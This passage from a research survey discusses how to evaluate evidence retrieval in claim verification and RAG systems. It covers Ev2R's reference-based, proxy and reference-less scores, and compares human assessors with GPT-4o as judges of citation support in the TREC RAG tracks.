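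Checking only the cited text cannot reveal evidence elsewhere that undermines it, such as the second Wikipedia page with a different ranking for Pakistan's GDP. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that accepts only a verdict of "conflicting evidence" if its judge model finds some passages that support a claim and others that contradict it. The system accepts "supported" only if the judge reports that the evidence covers the claim's assertions, and otherwise falls back to "not enough information". These rules should prevent some unsupported verdicts, but the same model gives both the verdict and the report of coverage, and the conflict rule works only if the search found evidence on both sides.

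### Scoring with the reference, the verdict or neither

*Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2026) compares three ways of scoring retrieved evidence. A reference-based score splits the retrieved and the annotated evidence into individual facts and measures how many facts in each set the other set supports. A proxy score ignores the annotated evidence and measures how confidently a trained model reaches the benchmark's verdict from the retrieved evidence. A reference-less score splits the claim into facts and uses a language model to judge how many of them the retrieved evidence addresses. The Ev2R score is the average of the reference-based F1 and the proxy score.

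Akhtar and colleagues tested the scores on AVeriTeC, FEVER and VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with nearly identical passages, some supporting the claim and some refuting it. The table shows how well each score correlated with whether the retrieved evidence led to the same verdict as the reference evidence. For AVeriTeC, people judged whether the verdicts matched. For FEVER and VitaminC, the researchers compared the verdicts attached to different sets of annotated evidence for the same claim.

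| Score | VitaminC | FEVER | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR (word matching with the reference) | 0.030 | −0.010 | 0.152 |
| Reference-based F1, using GPT-4o | 0.215 | 0.143 | 0.295 |
| Reference-less, using GPT-4o | 0.014 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| Proxy | 0.456 | 0.290 | 0.487 |
| Ev2R, using GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.366 | 0.500 |

Word matching, which earlier evaluations of AVeriTeC relied on, did badly. The proxy has an advantage in this comparison because it predicts verdicts, and the target is agreement on verdicts, and because it was trained on claims from all three datasets. Ev2R's lead over the proxy on AVeriTeC is tiny for a sample of 278 ratings, so the case for combining the two depends more on the kinds of error each one makes.

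Incomplete annotations are still a problem for the reference-based score. For a claim that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by its diaspora, the reference evidence ranked the country seventh and the retrieved evidence ranked it sixth. Both rankings refute the claim, but they differ, so the retrieved evidence scored poorly.

The proxy would give credit for that alternative. However, it assumes the benchmark's verdict is correct, which is risky for "not enough information" claims because annotators may have missed the decisive evidence. The proxy's model can also reach the right verdict through shortcuts such as shared words.

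The reference-less score needs neither the annotated evidence nor the verdict. It fails on VitaminC, probably because it counts a fact as addressed whether the evidence supports or refutes it. Two passages that lead to opposite verdicts can therefore get the same score.

Ev2R does little about over-selection. Akhtar and colleagues treat adding redundant sentences as a harmless change that should not affect a good score. When they added some, reference-based precision did not change and recall fell by 0.1 percent. This approach is sensible for judging whether evidence is adequate, but a developer who wants minimal groups would also need a deletion test.

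### Human and model judges of support

If models are to check support, we need to know how their judgements compare with those of people who see the same text. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, using answers from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection and write answers with citations. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged nearly 11,000 pairs of an answer sentence and a cited passage, taken from 45 submissions on 36 topics.

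Assessors who worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels chose the same label as GPT-4o (full, partial or no support) for 56 percent of 6,742 pairs. We would expect about 34 percent agreement by chance, given how often each used the three labels, so kappa is about 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" 2,338 times and GPT-4o 1,211 times, while GPT-4o chose "partial support" far more often than the assessors did.

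On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Showing the label first saves effort and may prevent careless mistakes. But people who see a suggested answer may simply accept it, so higher agreement doesn't show that the judgements were better.

Thakur and colleagues then asked an independent person to judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among those from the first condition, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time, with the NIST assessor 31 percent of the time, and with neither 18 percent of the time. Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative. The result counts against treating the assessor as right by default, but it cannot establish GPT-4o's accuracy because nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed.

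Judgments from a second model, Llama 3.1, also favored GPT-4o, and more strongly than the independent person's did. That could mean both models were right, or that models tend to make the same mistakes.

The assessors and GPT-4o made different errors. Assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. They also sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they knew the topic. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also labeled passages as "partial support" when they only shared a theme with the answer.

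These differences mattered less when averaged over many answers. The two kinds of judge put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's tau above 0.79). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern a year later with the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Its rankings of systems were close to those from human judgements, but its scores for individual queries varied more.

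In both years' evaluations, the judges looked at only the first passage cited for each sentence to save money. For a claim like the one about the Rodney King riots, they could rate the first citation as partial support at best, even if two citations together were sufficient. The results therefore show how well models judge single pieces of evidence, not whether they can judge a group.

### Asking people to judge evidence instead of finding it

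People can also check whether evidence is sufficient without searching for it themselves. The annotators of BrowseComp-Plus mainly did this, starting from documents that o3 had gathered. This approach should reduce omissions caused by limited time, but it favours evidence that o3 tends to find. Pooling results from several systems would reduce that bias. People can still overlook support even in a short passage, as the TREC assessors did.

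How researchers choose which answers to review also matters. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a check of a system that answers questions about cancer patients from their medical records. Reviewers judged whether the cited documents supported each of 96 answers fully, partly or not at all. Half of the answers agreed with the expert reference and half did not. The reviewers judged support separately from correctness, so a review like this can detect a correct answer with inadequate citations.

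However, two reviewers divided the 96 cases between them, so only one person judged each answer. The reviewers also saw the reference answer, which could make incomplete evidence look more convincing. Hiding the reference answer and having two people judge each case would remove both problems but double the work.

The same design would suit claim verification. Reviewers could judge a mixture of human and model selections without knowing who made them, including some with one piece of evidence removed. Their judgements would show where both kinds of selection contain too little or too much evidence. They would also give developers examples of evidence that is almost sufficient, which current tests of support checkers lack. The judgements still could not show that a list of evidence groups is complete.
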